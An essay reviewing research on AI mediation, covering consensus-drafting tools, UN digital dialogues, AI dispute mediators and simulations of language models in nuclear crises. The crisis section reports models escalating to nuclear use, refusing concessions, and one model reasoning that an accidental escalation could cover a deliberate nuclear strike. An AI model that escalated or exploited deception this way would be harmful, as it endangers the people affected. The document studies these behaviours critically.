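ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* describes a follow-up online dialogue and poll in June 2025 with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders. According to a project summary from the Paris Peace Forum (2025), the original findings informed the work of more than 170 local organisations. The summary's figures need some caution, because it reports that the project began with 420 peacebuilders, whereas Konya and colleagues put the total at around 138.

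### Asking a thousand Libyans

Remesh, the company whose platform Konya and colleagues used, had already supplied it to the United Nations. The UN has used it to run more than 60 "digital dialogues" since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Haiti and Bolivia. Some supported official negotiations, as in Libya, where the UN's acting envoy, Stephanie Williams, used them during the ceasefire talks.

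*ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), a notice from the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL), describes one such session in January 2021. After a committee of Libyan delegates met in Geneva, Williams used an AI-powered chat to ask participants about politics, security and the economy. More than 70 percent of them agreed that the committee's results were positive.

This is consultation, which is easier than drafting a text for rivals to sign. It can still help a mediator, because a quick survey can test delegates' claims that their people would never accept a compromise. But the mediator needs a figure for each side. Libya had rival authorities in the east and the west, and an overall figure of 70 percent could mean similar support in both regions, or overwhelming support in one and hostility in the other.

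Some people also have good reasons not to answer. In workshops that UNSMIL held on digital technology, young Libyans said it wasn't safe for many people to speak openly on some topics, and gave examples of arbitrary detention. They also said women often stay away from online spaces because of hate speech. One participant said state institutions sometimes misuse the platforms. Anonymity within the chat protects people from each other, but not necessarily from a government that can monitor their phones. If the most frightened people stay silent, the software will find common ground only among those who feel safe enough to answer.

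A larger sample doesn't fix this. The mission's later Structured Dialogue reached 10,451 people through virtual dialogues and online surveys, according to UNSMIL. But if one region's critics are afraid to take part, the results will misrepresent them as badly as the earlier thousand answers did.

### Agreeing on words

The most common objection to the Habermas Machine is that people can endorse the same text without understanding each other any better. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether the machine helps people find a "linguistic compromise" while leaving the underlying tensions unresolved. He notes that the experiments didn't measure respect, trust or empathy between participants. He also argues that people learn what their opponents value through the awkward parts of a real discussion, which the machine removes.

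Tessler and colleagues concede that participants in private mediation lose facial expressions and other nonverbal cues, along with the chance to build relationships. They recommend using the machine as one part of a larger process.

How much the loss matters depends on what the text is for. Two armies can observe a ceasefire line without empathy if both know where it is. But the residents and shopkeepers will keep meeting every day, and a text they produced without speaking to each other may not help much when a delivery van blocks a street party. Their statement should come after the conversations between members, or at least alongside them.

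Palomo Hernández objects to the goal itself. Because the machine must produce a statement, it can't report that two positions are irreconcilable, though in a democracy that is sometimes the honest conclusion. On this reading, Habermas wanted people to be open to agreement when they argue, but didn't think an argument had failed if they didn't reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar criticism to a scholar named Volpe.

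Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can contain many views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The 2025 paper on the collective will adds that a different prompt could have the machine highlight areas of dissent. Both points are right about what the technology can do. But the designers trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and people may find a frank list of disagreements less pleasant to endorse than a smooth paragraph. A mediator could get round this by always including a candidate statement that lists what the sides still dispute, whatever its predicted score.

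Palomo Hernández also complains that the designers, with help from an AI, decided what people could discuss. This is a fair criticism of the experiments but a weaker one of the machine, as Palomo Hernández admits, because participants could instead be allowed to choose their own questions, as they should be in mediation.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that several critics think endorsement alone is not a sufficient measure. People should also be able to trace, contest and change how the system used their contributions. On the high street, each sentence of the draft could link to the remarks behind it, so that a shopkeeper who wrote about deliveries could see that the model had turned her point into one about parking. *Habermolt* instead responds to the complaint that people still have to read, write and come back, and explores having AI representatives deliberate for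 them. This would save time, but it would take people out of the process when they are best placed to notice a mistake.

### When the sides aren't equal

A balanced text can also hide how unequal a conflict is. In the project by Konya and colleagues, people in every group supported a demand that world leaders recognise the trauma of both sides. On its own, that demand leaves out who controls the territory, who has an army and who can cross a checkpoint.

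The organisers were aware of the problem. They gave each group equal weight in the results regardless of its size, included Israelis and Palestinians among the reviewers and the technical team, and left political positions to the participants, who did call for an end to the occupation. These steps were sensible, but weighting the groups equally doesn't make them equally powerful outside the process.

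Scoring sentences by minimum agreement protects a small group from being outvoted, but it also gives the stronger side a veto over any sentence that describes its advantage. Suppose 95 percent of shopkeepers want the statement to record that they alone could lose their livelihoods, and only 30 percent of residents agree. The sentence scores 30 and is dropped. The final text would refer to "the concerns of everyone who uses the street", which hides the difference between a spoiled Saturday and a bankrupt shop. One remedy is for the joint statement to include a page from each side that the other side can read but can't edit.

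### Testing whether both sides mean the same thing

Both sides might vote for the sentence "The street will close on Sundays once deliveries are protected" while interpreting it differently. The residents may think the street will close next spring, after the council has painted a loading bay, while the shopkeepers may think it will close only when they agree that deliveries are protected. Minimum agreement could be 90 percent, and the dispute would still restart in April.

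The mediator can look for this before the vote by putting the same practical questions to each side in private:

- Who decides whether deliveries are protected?
- Will cars be able to use the street on the first Sunday in May?
- What happens if takings fall by a tenth?

If the two sides answer differently, they have agreed on the wording but still disagree about the street. A language model is well suited to writing these questions because it can search a draft for words like "once", "reasonable" and "appropriate" and generate cases where their meaning would matter.

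Diplomats sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose because a precise one would prevent a deal. This can be legitimate if both sides know they are doing it. A model trained to maximise endorsement could end up producing vague wording without either side knowing, and each might then believe it had won the point.

A better draft for the high street might read: "The street will close to cars from eleven until five on eight Sundays, starting in March. Delivery vehicles can use it until eleven. Both groups will see the shops' takings before deciding whether to continue. We still disagree about Saturdays." This draft would probably get fewer votes than a sentence about a lively high street, but everyone who voted for it would know what will change in March.

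## Calming negotiators and proposing terms

The draft statement left the residents and shopkeepers disagreeing about Saturdays. They have to bargain to settle that, and people often lose their tempers when they bargain with opponents they resent. An AI mediator can try to calm them, suggest a deal, or do both at once.

### Anger in return for anger

The psychologist Dean Pruitt described how disputes escalate when one person expresses anger, the other responds angrily, and both harden their positions. Anger can help when people are negotiating a new deal, because the other side may make concessions to save it. Hale and colleagues explain that disputes are different because people are looking back at a wrong they think they have suffered, so anger tends to provoke retaliation.

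*Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation* (Brett, Shapiro and Lytle, 1998) found that very one-sided outcomes were associated with frequent exchanges of hostile messages. It also tested three ways to stop these exchanges and found that a negotiator can do so by communicating differently. For example, a resident who hears "we'll see you in court" from shopkeepers could ask what they most need to protect, or point out that everyone has spent ten minutes making threats.

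A mediator can shorten angry exchanges without preventing every angry reply. In an invented example where an angry message draws an angry reply 80 percent of the time, the average angry exchange lasts five messages, and about one in five reaches eight. If the mediator cuts the chance of an angry reply to 60 percent, the average falls to two and a half messages, and about one in 36 reaches eight.

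Some people don't respond to anger with anger because they are too vulnerable to risk it. Hale and Gratch cite research on online disputes in which the effect of anger depended on how vulnerable the other person was. A shopkeeper who is behind on her rent may stay polite through a humiliating meeting, and a mediator that monitors only tone would classify her as content. They also cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely. The mediator's aim is to keep anger from escalating, which doesn't require everyone to sound pleasant.

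### The jersey dispute in detail

Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI mediator could do this in the quarrel over a basketball jersey. All 164 human disputants played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Fifty-five disputes had an AI mediator, 50 had an untrained human volunteer, and 59 had no mediator.

The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models from 2025. The smaller one read each message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger one wrote a message to both sides. The AI mediator intervened about seven times per dispute, and the human mediators about six.

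Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages. Mediators tend to step in at heated moments, and tempers often cool after such moments without any help. To check whether this explained the drop, Hale and Gratch had the smaller model mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly at those points.

The measure of negative emotion is less convincing. It combined scores for anger, fear and sadness that another model, GPT-4.1, gave the sellers' messages. When people rated 50 of these messages, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Fear contributed as much to the result as anger did, and neither was quite statistically significant by itself.

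The buyer was played by a language model, which might have become more reasonable when the mediator asked it to. The human seller may therefore also have been responding to a nicer buyer rather than to the mediator. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people.

The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in what they proposed. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. One human told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. The AI offered specific packages, such as a brief apology from the buyer in exchange for a 20 percent store credit and the removal of the seller's review.

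These suggestions may have led to better deals. Each side had divided 100 points among the issues to show its priorities, and Hale and Gratch added up the points that both sides obtained. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, the total tended to be higher with the AI mediator than with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). A walkout counted as zero, so the total reflects both how many disputes ended in a deal and how good the deals were.

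The AI mediator didn't significantly reduce walkouts, which ended roughly half of the disputes with or without a mediator. That rate is unusually high, since only about one in five disputes ends without a deal when two people play out the same quarrel. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer because many human buyers don't get angry, and they wanted disputes that needed a mediator.

The sellers also spoke only for themselves. Nobody had to take the deal back to an association that could reject it.

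### Knowing when to step in

In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model could tell when a dispute needed a mediator. In the fuller version of the study, GPT-4 read 1,782 disputes between people over a jersey and rated the need for a mediator after each exchange. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.2 in those that ended with one. The ratings were also higher when participants later reported more frustration.

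So the model could detect when talks were failing, but it is less clear how early, because the averages include the final exchanges, when the failure would have been obvious to anyone.

The same team then put untrained human mediators into 98 live disputes between people. The parties reached a deal in 81 percent of the disputes where the mediator spoke and in 77 percent of those where the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. The mediators had a higher opinion of their own help than the buyers and sellers did.

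Hale and colleagues also compared when each mediator stepped in with when GPT-4o would have. Among the half of mediators whose timing was closest to the model's, 11 percent of disputes ended without a deal, compared with 29 percent in the other half. The model may have good timing, but calm disputes could also explain the difference, because a human and a model would both stay quiet in them and they would probably have ended well anyway.

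### Finding a trade

Suppose the residents want the street closed every Saturday, with delivery vans out by 8 a.m. The shopkeepers want it open every Saturday, and vans allowed until noon on any day it does close. The mediator asks each side to divide 100 points between the two issues.

| | Saturdays | Delivery hours |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 70 | 30 |
| Shopkeepers | 40 | 60 |

The obvious compromise is to meet halfway on both issues, closing every other Saturday and allowing vans until ten. If half of what a side wants is worth half the points, each side gets 50.

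The two groups can do better by trading. If the residents get every Saturday and the shopkeepers get deliveries until noon, the residents have 70 points and the shopkeepers have 60. The extra points are the joint gains, and neither side had to be talked out of anything it wanted.

To find the trade, the mediator compares how much each side cares about one issue relative to the other. The residents care more than twice as much about Saturdays as about deliveries, while the shopkeepers care two-thirds as much about Saturdays as about deliveries. Saturdays should therefore go to the residents and deliveries to the shopkeepers. If the shopkeepers complain that the residents gain more, the mediator can propose leaving the street open one Saturday in eleven, which gives each side about 64 points.

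The jersey experiment made this much easier than it would be in real life, because the mediators could see both sides' points. A real mediator has to ask for them, and a party may lie. Suppose the shopkeepers have guessed the residents' points and claim to put 65 on Saturdays and 35 on deliveries. The same method still gives them the delivery hours, but it now opens the street about one Saturday in four to even out the totals. The shopkeepers end up with 70 points by their true priorities, and the residents with 52.

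Honest answers can be unreliable too. Hale and Gratch asked people for their priorities again after the dispute, and the two sets of answers correlated only moderately (0.58 on average). A mediator should recheck priorities before proposing a final package.

Disputes between groups have a problem that the jersey dispute doesn't, because a group's points are averages. Suppose 12 of the 20 shopkeepers depend on deliveries and put 20 points on Saturdays and 80 on deliveries. The other eight depend on customers who drive in on Saturdays, and they put 70 points on Saturdays and 30 on deliveries. The group's average is still 40 for Saturdays and 60 for deliveries. But the trade gives each of those eight only 30 points, while meeting halfway would have given them 50.

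The head of the association would then have to defend a deal that leaves two-fifths of her members worse off than the obvious compromise. A mediator should work out how a deal would affect each part of a group before proposing it. Here it might look for something extra to offer the eight, such as free Saturday parking behind the church.

### Things people won't trade

An issue is called sacred when people refuse to trade it for money or convenience. Suppose the only place for a loading bay is where the town's war memorial stands. A shopkeeper whose grandfather's name is on the memorial won't agree to move it, whatever the council offers.

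The points can't represent his view. If he puts 40 on the memorial, the mediator will infer that he would give it up for anything worth 41. If he puts all 100 on it, the mediator will infer that he doesn't care about deliveries, which he does. Either way, the mediator will propose deals he finds insulting, and if it responds to each refusal by raising the offer, it may make him angrier.

The mediator should instead treat the memorial as fixed and look for trades among the remaining issues. It can also ask what he is protecting, because he may refuse to let the council move the memorial for the sake of vans but accept a new site that the veterans' families choose. He may also be bluffing, since calling something sacred is a good way to avoid bargaining over it. The mediator can't be sure, but it can ask whether he held the same view before the loading bay came up.

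An issue can also matter much more at the end of a negotiation than the points assigned to it would imply. Human sellers in the jersey experiment put an average of only 15 points on receiving an apology. Yet in the transcript described at the start, the two sides settled the refund and then the deal collapsed over who would apologise. A mediator relying on average priorities would have treated the hardest issue as already settled.

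Some issues are hard to settle because they can't be divided. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, notes that theorists usually treat indivisible goods as a version of Fearon's other problems, private information and commitment. For example, if there is room for only one loading bay, outside either the bakery or the butcher's, a mediator can propose a coin toss. Both shops might prefer that to a long fight, but the loser has every reason to reopen the argument afterwards, so somebody other than the mediator has to enforce the result.

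### Pressure and lasting peace

Mediators between states can add pressure or rewards to their proposals. In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared facilitation, formulation and manipulation in international crises from 1918 to 2001. These three styles roughly match Zartman and Touval's communicator, formulator and manipulator roles. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement, while facilitation did the most for lasting reductions in tension.

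Mediation appears to make agreements much more likely, though the size of the effect is uncertain because estimates vary with the method used. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, estimated that mediation raised the chance of a crisis ending in a treaty, armistice or ceasefire by 32 to 36 percentage points. In a second dataset, the estimate was 11 points in a simple analysis and 43 in one that modelled which conflicts get mediators.

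The settlement rate of mediated disputes depends heavily on which disputes get a mediator. About 30 percent of crises between 1918 and 1996 had one, according to a figure cited by Fey and Ramsay. Suppose that mediation has no effect, that easy disputes settle 80 percent of the time and that hard ones settle 20 percent of the time. If mediators take 80 hard disputes and 20 easy ones, 32 percent of their cases will settle. With those numbers reversed, 68 percent will. Mediation could therefore look like a failure or a success even though it had no effect.

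Beardsley found that states mostly accept mediation when a deal already looks manageable or when one of them wants to play for time, although people often assume that mediators get the hard cases. President Carter gets much of the credit for the 1978 Camp David Accords between Egypt and Israel, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already taken the political risk of visiting Jerusalem the year before. Rohner concludes that this selection can bias estimates of mediation's effect in either direction, and adds that mediators without leverage often get unpromising cases because powerful states aren't interested in those disputes. Experimenters avoid this bias by deciding which disputes get a mediator, as Hale and Gratch did.

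Beardsley (2008) argues in *Agreement without peace?* that mediation helps adversaries settle in the short run but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached without it. The mediator creates artificial incentives that weaken as its influence fades.

An example based on Rohner's version of Fearon's model shows how this could happen. Two sides are dividing something worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, so each values a fight at 55 and would reject an even split, which is worth 50. A powerful mediator then promises each side aid worth 6 for as long as they keep the peace. This raises the value of an even split to 56, so both accept it. When the aid stops, the split is worth 50 again, and both would rather fight.

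If a mediator without money persuades each side that its real chance of winning is 55 percent, a fight is worth 45 to each, and the even split remains attractive after the mediator leaves. This kind of deal is more durable, but only if both sides keep believing the mediator.

The historical cases are less clear-cut. Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, gives Rwanda as an example of too much pressure. Outside powers pushed the government and the rebels into the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised peacekeepers, but the force arrived late and was weaker than expected. Hutu extremists who had been left out of the process then had an opening to establish their dominance, and the genocide followed in 1994. In Bosnia, the American envoy Richard Holbrooke pushed for a settlement while NATO was bombing Serb positions in 1995, and the Dayton Accords followed later that year, after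 the bombing had ended. This pressure stopped the killing after gentler mediation had failed, although Beardsley doubts that the peace could sustain itself.

Beardsley advises saving heavy pressure for stopping or preventing mass bloodshed. Research on ethnic conflicts in Africa points to the same trade-off. In *Crisis managers but not conflict resolvers*, Quinn, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2013) found that mediators were very effective at managing crises in the short term, especially when they were more intrusive, but had no significant effect on whether violence returned.

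Light mediation doesn't guarantee a lasting peace either. After Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg reanalysed the evidence on leverage, Beardsley accepted in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021) that lighter mediation does less to stabilise peace than the original analysis suggested, but maintains that almost all of the original findings still hold.

The mediation in the Indonesian province of Aceh is the closest of these cases to what an AI mediator could do. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, could not reward or punish either side, but he helped the government and the Free Aceh Movement work out an agreement that turned the rebels into a legitimate political force. By then the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains had given both sides reasons to stop fighting. Beardsley warns that this kind of mediation works well when the two sides are ready to end a conflict but has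 difficulty making them ready.

### A mediator that never gets tired

An AI mediator has no aid to withdraw, but it can wear people down. If it proposes a new package every time somebody says no, the shopkeepers may accept the sixth because they want to go home. They may also accept it because the AI argued well, but the persuasion experiments described earlier found that the effects of such arguments fade. In either case, their reason for signing could disappear soon after the talks, as the promised aid did in the numerical example.

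Nobody has tested whether this happens. The jersey disputes ended when one side accepted a proposal or walked out, and no seller had to send a real refund. The participants also had an artificial incentive to settle, because they lost a bonus of up to $3 if either side left without a deal. Their agreements don't show which terms people would still honour a month later.

The danger arguably depends more on the deal than on how quickly the AI proposes it. If the shopkeepers accept car-free Saturdays in exchange for deliveries until noon, they have a reason to keep the agreement for as long as the vans get through, without the mediator paying them to cooperate. Before the two sides sign, the mediator could privately ask each why it would still want the deal in a year. The shopkeepers would give a better answer if they pointed to the deliveries than if they said they were sick of arguing.

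The mediator should also let the parties make the first proposals. Hale and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on an AI that does well at first, even if it fails later. They also warn that a mediator shouldn't dominate a dispute so much that the parties defer to it. When somebody rejects a package, the mediator should find out why before offering another. It could also limit itself to, say, three packages per session, so that the shopkeepers have time to consult absent members.

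Stalling may be a bigger problem for AI mediators than for human ones. Beardsley found that some governments accept mediation to buy time, and a mediator that costs almost nothing and is always available makes that easier. If the council plans to close the street in March unless somebody objects, the residents can keep the shopkeepers talking until then. A human mediator would eventually give up, but an AI mediator needs a deadline that both sides set at the start and an instruction to stop if one side keeps rejecting proposals without saying what it would accept.

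## Using AI in a crisis between states

Most of the evidence about AI in crises between states comes from models that play or advise a national leader, not from AI mediators. Some of it also applies to mediators, because they too have to read a briefing and judge what each side intends. It therefore matters if models misread each other or change their answer when somebody repeats the question. But how a model behaves when told to win is weak evidence of how it would behave when told to serve both sides, because a mediator has no territory to lose or missiles to launch.

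### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models played against each other and against copies of themselves. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons, and the other a much larger army.

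Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked from 30 described actions, each with a score they couldn't see. The scores included −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike, and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program sometimes replaced it with a more severe one to simulate an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell when this had happened.

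At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule turned into full-scale war.

Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include merely announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. They escalated in response more often than they complied.

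Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. But the models did choose to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, in about 7 percent of their choices, which a mediator in a real crisis would welcome. Payne's conclusion that the models never chose accommodation or withdrawal, only less violence, is therefore slightly too strong.

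GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline, and in those games it typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. But the deadline scenarios also had different stories, some about national survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### A benchmark with far less nuclear use

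*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times.

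| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Lead a state against another model for many turns | Recommend one action, with no reply from the other side |
| Nuclear threats or use | At least 41% of choices, counting alerts | 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model |
| Nuclear use | At least once in 95% of games | Under 2% of answers for every model |
| Concessions on offer | Eight, never chosen | None, apart from not escalating |

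In both studies, models threatened to use nuclear weapons much more readily than they used them. The studies differ on how often models used them, but part of that gap arises because Payne's figure counts games rather than choices. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If each had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. That is about half of the 95 percent that Payne observed, and differences between the models tested can't fully explain the rest, since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

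The benchmark can't confirm or refute the finding that threats provoke escalation, because each of its crises stops after one answer.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models of GPT-4's generation run eight countries in a 14-day simulation, and all the models escalated, sometimes suddenly. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Those models are now obsolete, so the studies are mainly useful as history. Their finding that small changes to a scenario can change the outcome has held up better than their findings about particular models.

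### How much the set-up decides

Payne's scenarios pushed the models towards escalation. In one, "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and in another, backing down would cost the country its allies. The rules also favoured escalation, so refusing to make concessions was often good strategy. Whichever side chose the more severe action gained territory, which meant that a side proposing a ceasefire lost ground if its opponent did anything harsher. A game could end in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or a time limit, but not in a negotiated settlement.

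The set-up only partly explains how far the models escalated. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond talk of nuclear weapons.

A short instruction can greatly reduce how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's game with one small model. Telling the model to think through de-escalation strategies before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 percent, and giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

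This is encouraging for anyone writing instructions for a mediator, but the score didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommends restraint would score very well but would give bad advice to a state facing the kind of aggressor Jervis describes.

The language of a question can change the advice a model gives as well as the facts it states. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised the only nuclear-armed side in an invented conflict. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model decided only what to do in the tenth. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

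For mediation, the benchmark's most important limit may be its list of options. On arms control, models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of the eight refused about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A mediator works mostly with conditional offers, so a test that leaves them out can greatly overstate how often a model would refuse to cooperate in talks.

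People and models can also respond differently to the same options. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the briefings and options that groups of students had received in four training exercises, including one about Taiwan and one about Greenland. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, they did so 16 to 33 percent of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random among three to six options.

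All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, but their explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation. An official who judged an AI adviser by its tone could easily overestimate how cautious it was.

### The missing experiment

No published simulation of a military crisis appears to include an AI mediator between players representing states. *WarAgent*, a 2023 simulation of countries at war, had AI negotiators but, according to *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), no mediation.

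*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing AI mediation between states. It tested eight AI mediators on 40 scenarios adapted from real disputes. Five of the disputes were international, though not necessarily between governments. Another model played all the parties. The researchers kept only scenarios that had failed to settle three times without a mediator, and the mediators couldn't see what each party privately wanted.

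On average, the mediators closed 22 percent of the remaining disagreement in international disputes, compared with 41 percent in disputes over transactions. If the parties would have reached 40 points on a 100-point agreement scale without help, closing 22 percent of the remaining gap would bring them to about 53. That would be useful progress but could still leave them far from a treaty.

The two mediators that spoke most often were among the least effective. All eight mediators did worse when both parties were instructed to be emotionally reactive, which is discouraging for their use in a crisis. But the parties were software, so the experiment can't show whether a mediator would prevent an attack.

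*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested two AI players without a mediator. The players repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. Each did best by attacking a passive opponent, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each set of conditions, using four models.

| Conditions | Games ending in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, no messages, unknown length | 65% |
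| The same, with a shared log of messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, no messages, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, no messages, exactly ten rounds | 100% |

The log helped even though the messages were not binding. But when games with messages still ended in an attack, the attack was more often one-sided than in games without them. Reassuring messages may have left some players exposed, so a mediator that passes on a promise should also say what evidence supports it.

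The last row shows how deadlines can be dangerous. When players know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round, so both have a reason to attack earlier. A deadline in a high street dispute stops one side from stalling, and missing it delays everyone. But in an armed crisis, a mediator should avoid any deadline that lets whoever is ahead on the last day keep everything.

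### What negotiators and mediators do with it

Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy, uses AI on drafts of a peace deal with Ukraine. According to 24 Канал, he said one can ask it for a text that reflects Russia's position, and also how to argue Russia's concerns more persuasively and resolve them. Russia, Ukraine, the United States and Europe were preparing for four-way talks at the time.

This advice is still one-sided, but the part about resolving Russia's concerns could be useful to both sides if it turned a general complaint into a clause that Ukraine could answer. A mediator would ask the same question about Ukraine's concerns and then look for wording that deals with both. It isn't known whether AI changed any draft.

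If both governments work this way, each new draft may contain better arguments for the side that wrote it. The experiment by Huq and colleagues on one-sided writing help gives some reason to expect positions to harden. But diplomats, unlike the participants in that experiment, expect the other side to argue its case.

Mediators describe more modest uses. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. It identifies possible uses including summarising information, translating, exploring scenarios and monitoring agreements. The participants worried about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The paper treats AI as help for a mediator rather than a replacement, and recommends starting with a small trial of a scenario tool that the mediator controls. It proposes these uses but reports no results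 from them. The UN has used AI in the digital dialogues described earlier, but to consult the public rather than bargain with governments.

CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes a scenario tool of this kind for Ukraine. Users put together an agreement from 20 negotiating items, covering territory, security, economics and justice, and the simulator estimates whether it would last. It can show a mediator which combinations deserve a closer look. Its estimates of what each side would accept are harder to trust, because governments have good reasons to hide that.

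General chatbots still give fairly poor advice about conflicts. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (2026) gave six models an average score of 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier. In the 2025 round, the institute's researchers scored answers about Syria, Sudan and Mexico on ten criteria, such as whether the model did its due diligence and disclosed risks. A mediator can reasonably use such a model to generate questions, but shouldn't rely on it for a plan.

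### New ways to misread an opponent

Suppose one state's supply ship has engine trouble and drifts towards a disputed reef. The other state's AI adviser interprets this as preparation for a landing and recommends sending a frigate. The first state's adviser interprets the frigate as the start of a blockade and recommends air cover. This could happen within minutes, before the captain has reported the engine trouble.

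Speed is a plausible danger, but none of these simulations tested it because they ran in turns without a clock. Elbaum and Panter point out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow down so that tempers can cool. AI can also produce more analysis than leaders have time to read. The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the length of the recorded discussions among President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders would have to rely on a summary, which could omit a warning.

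A mediator could ask both sides to wait an hour while it finds out why the ship is drifting. It would still need evidence of the engine trouble, because a state might lie about it. After one simulated accident, Claude noted that its opponent didn't know the escalation was accidental, and that this could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

In simulations, AI models have **confidently misread their opponents' intent**. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to winning with one turn left before the deadline. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike but still predicted only another threat, and full-scale nuclear war followed.

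A model can also misunderstand foreign-policy vocabulary. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) quotes Benjamin Jensen, of CSIS, on early tests in which AI connected "deterrence" with law enforcement and "Arctic" with snow, and ended up speculating about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Nobody would act on that, but a tired official could miss a subtler mistake of the same kind.

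An official who asks an AI model a question only once may not realise how much its answer can vary. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Asking several times and showing all the answers would reveal this uncertainty, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

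Models also give different advice to different countries. The benchmark's models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. An earlier test, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, found that models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The tests used different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, and some differences between countries may reflect real military doctrines. Still, a model may give cautious advice to one side in a crisis and aggressive advice to the other.

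The effect of **both sides relying on the same model** is harder to predict. Suppose two states put their forces on alert as a precaution, and each asks a model what the other's alert means. Each model mistakes a precaution for an attack one time in ten. If the states use different models whose mistakes are unrelated, both states misread the other's alert in 1 percent of such crises, and at least one does in 19 percent. If they use the same model and it always makes the same mistake for both, both figures are 10 percent. Sharing a model would then make it less likely that at least one state misreads the other, but ten times as likely that both do, which could set off a spiral of escalation.

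In Payne's games between copies of the same model, two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed below nuclear use, while two copies of Claude reached it by the fourth turn. This is very weak evidence, because there was only one such game per model and the scenarios differed. A shared model might even help by giving both governments the same forecast of a war, which could reduce the honest disagreements about strength described earlier.

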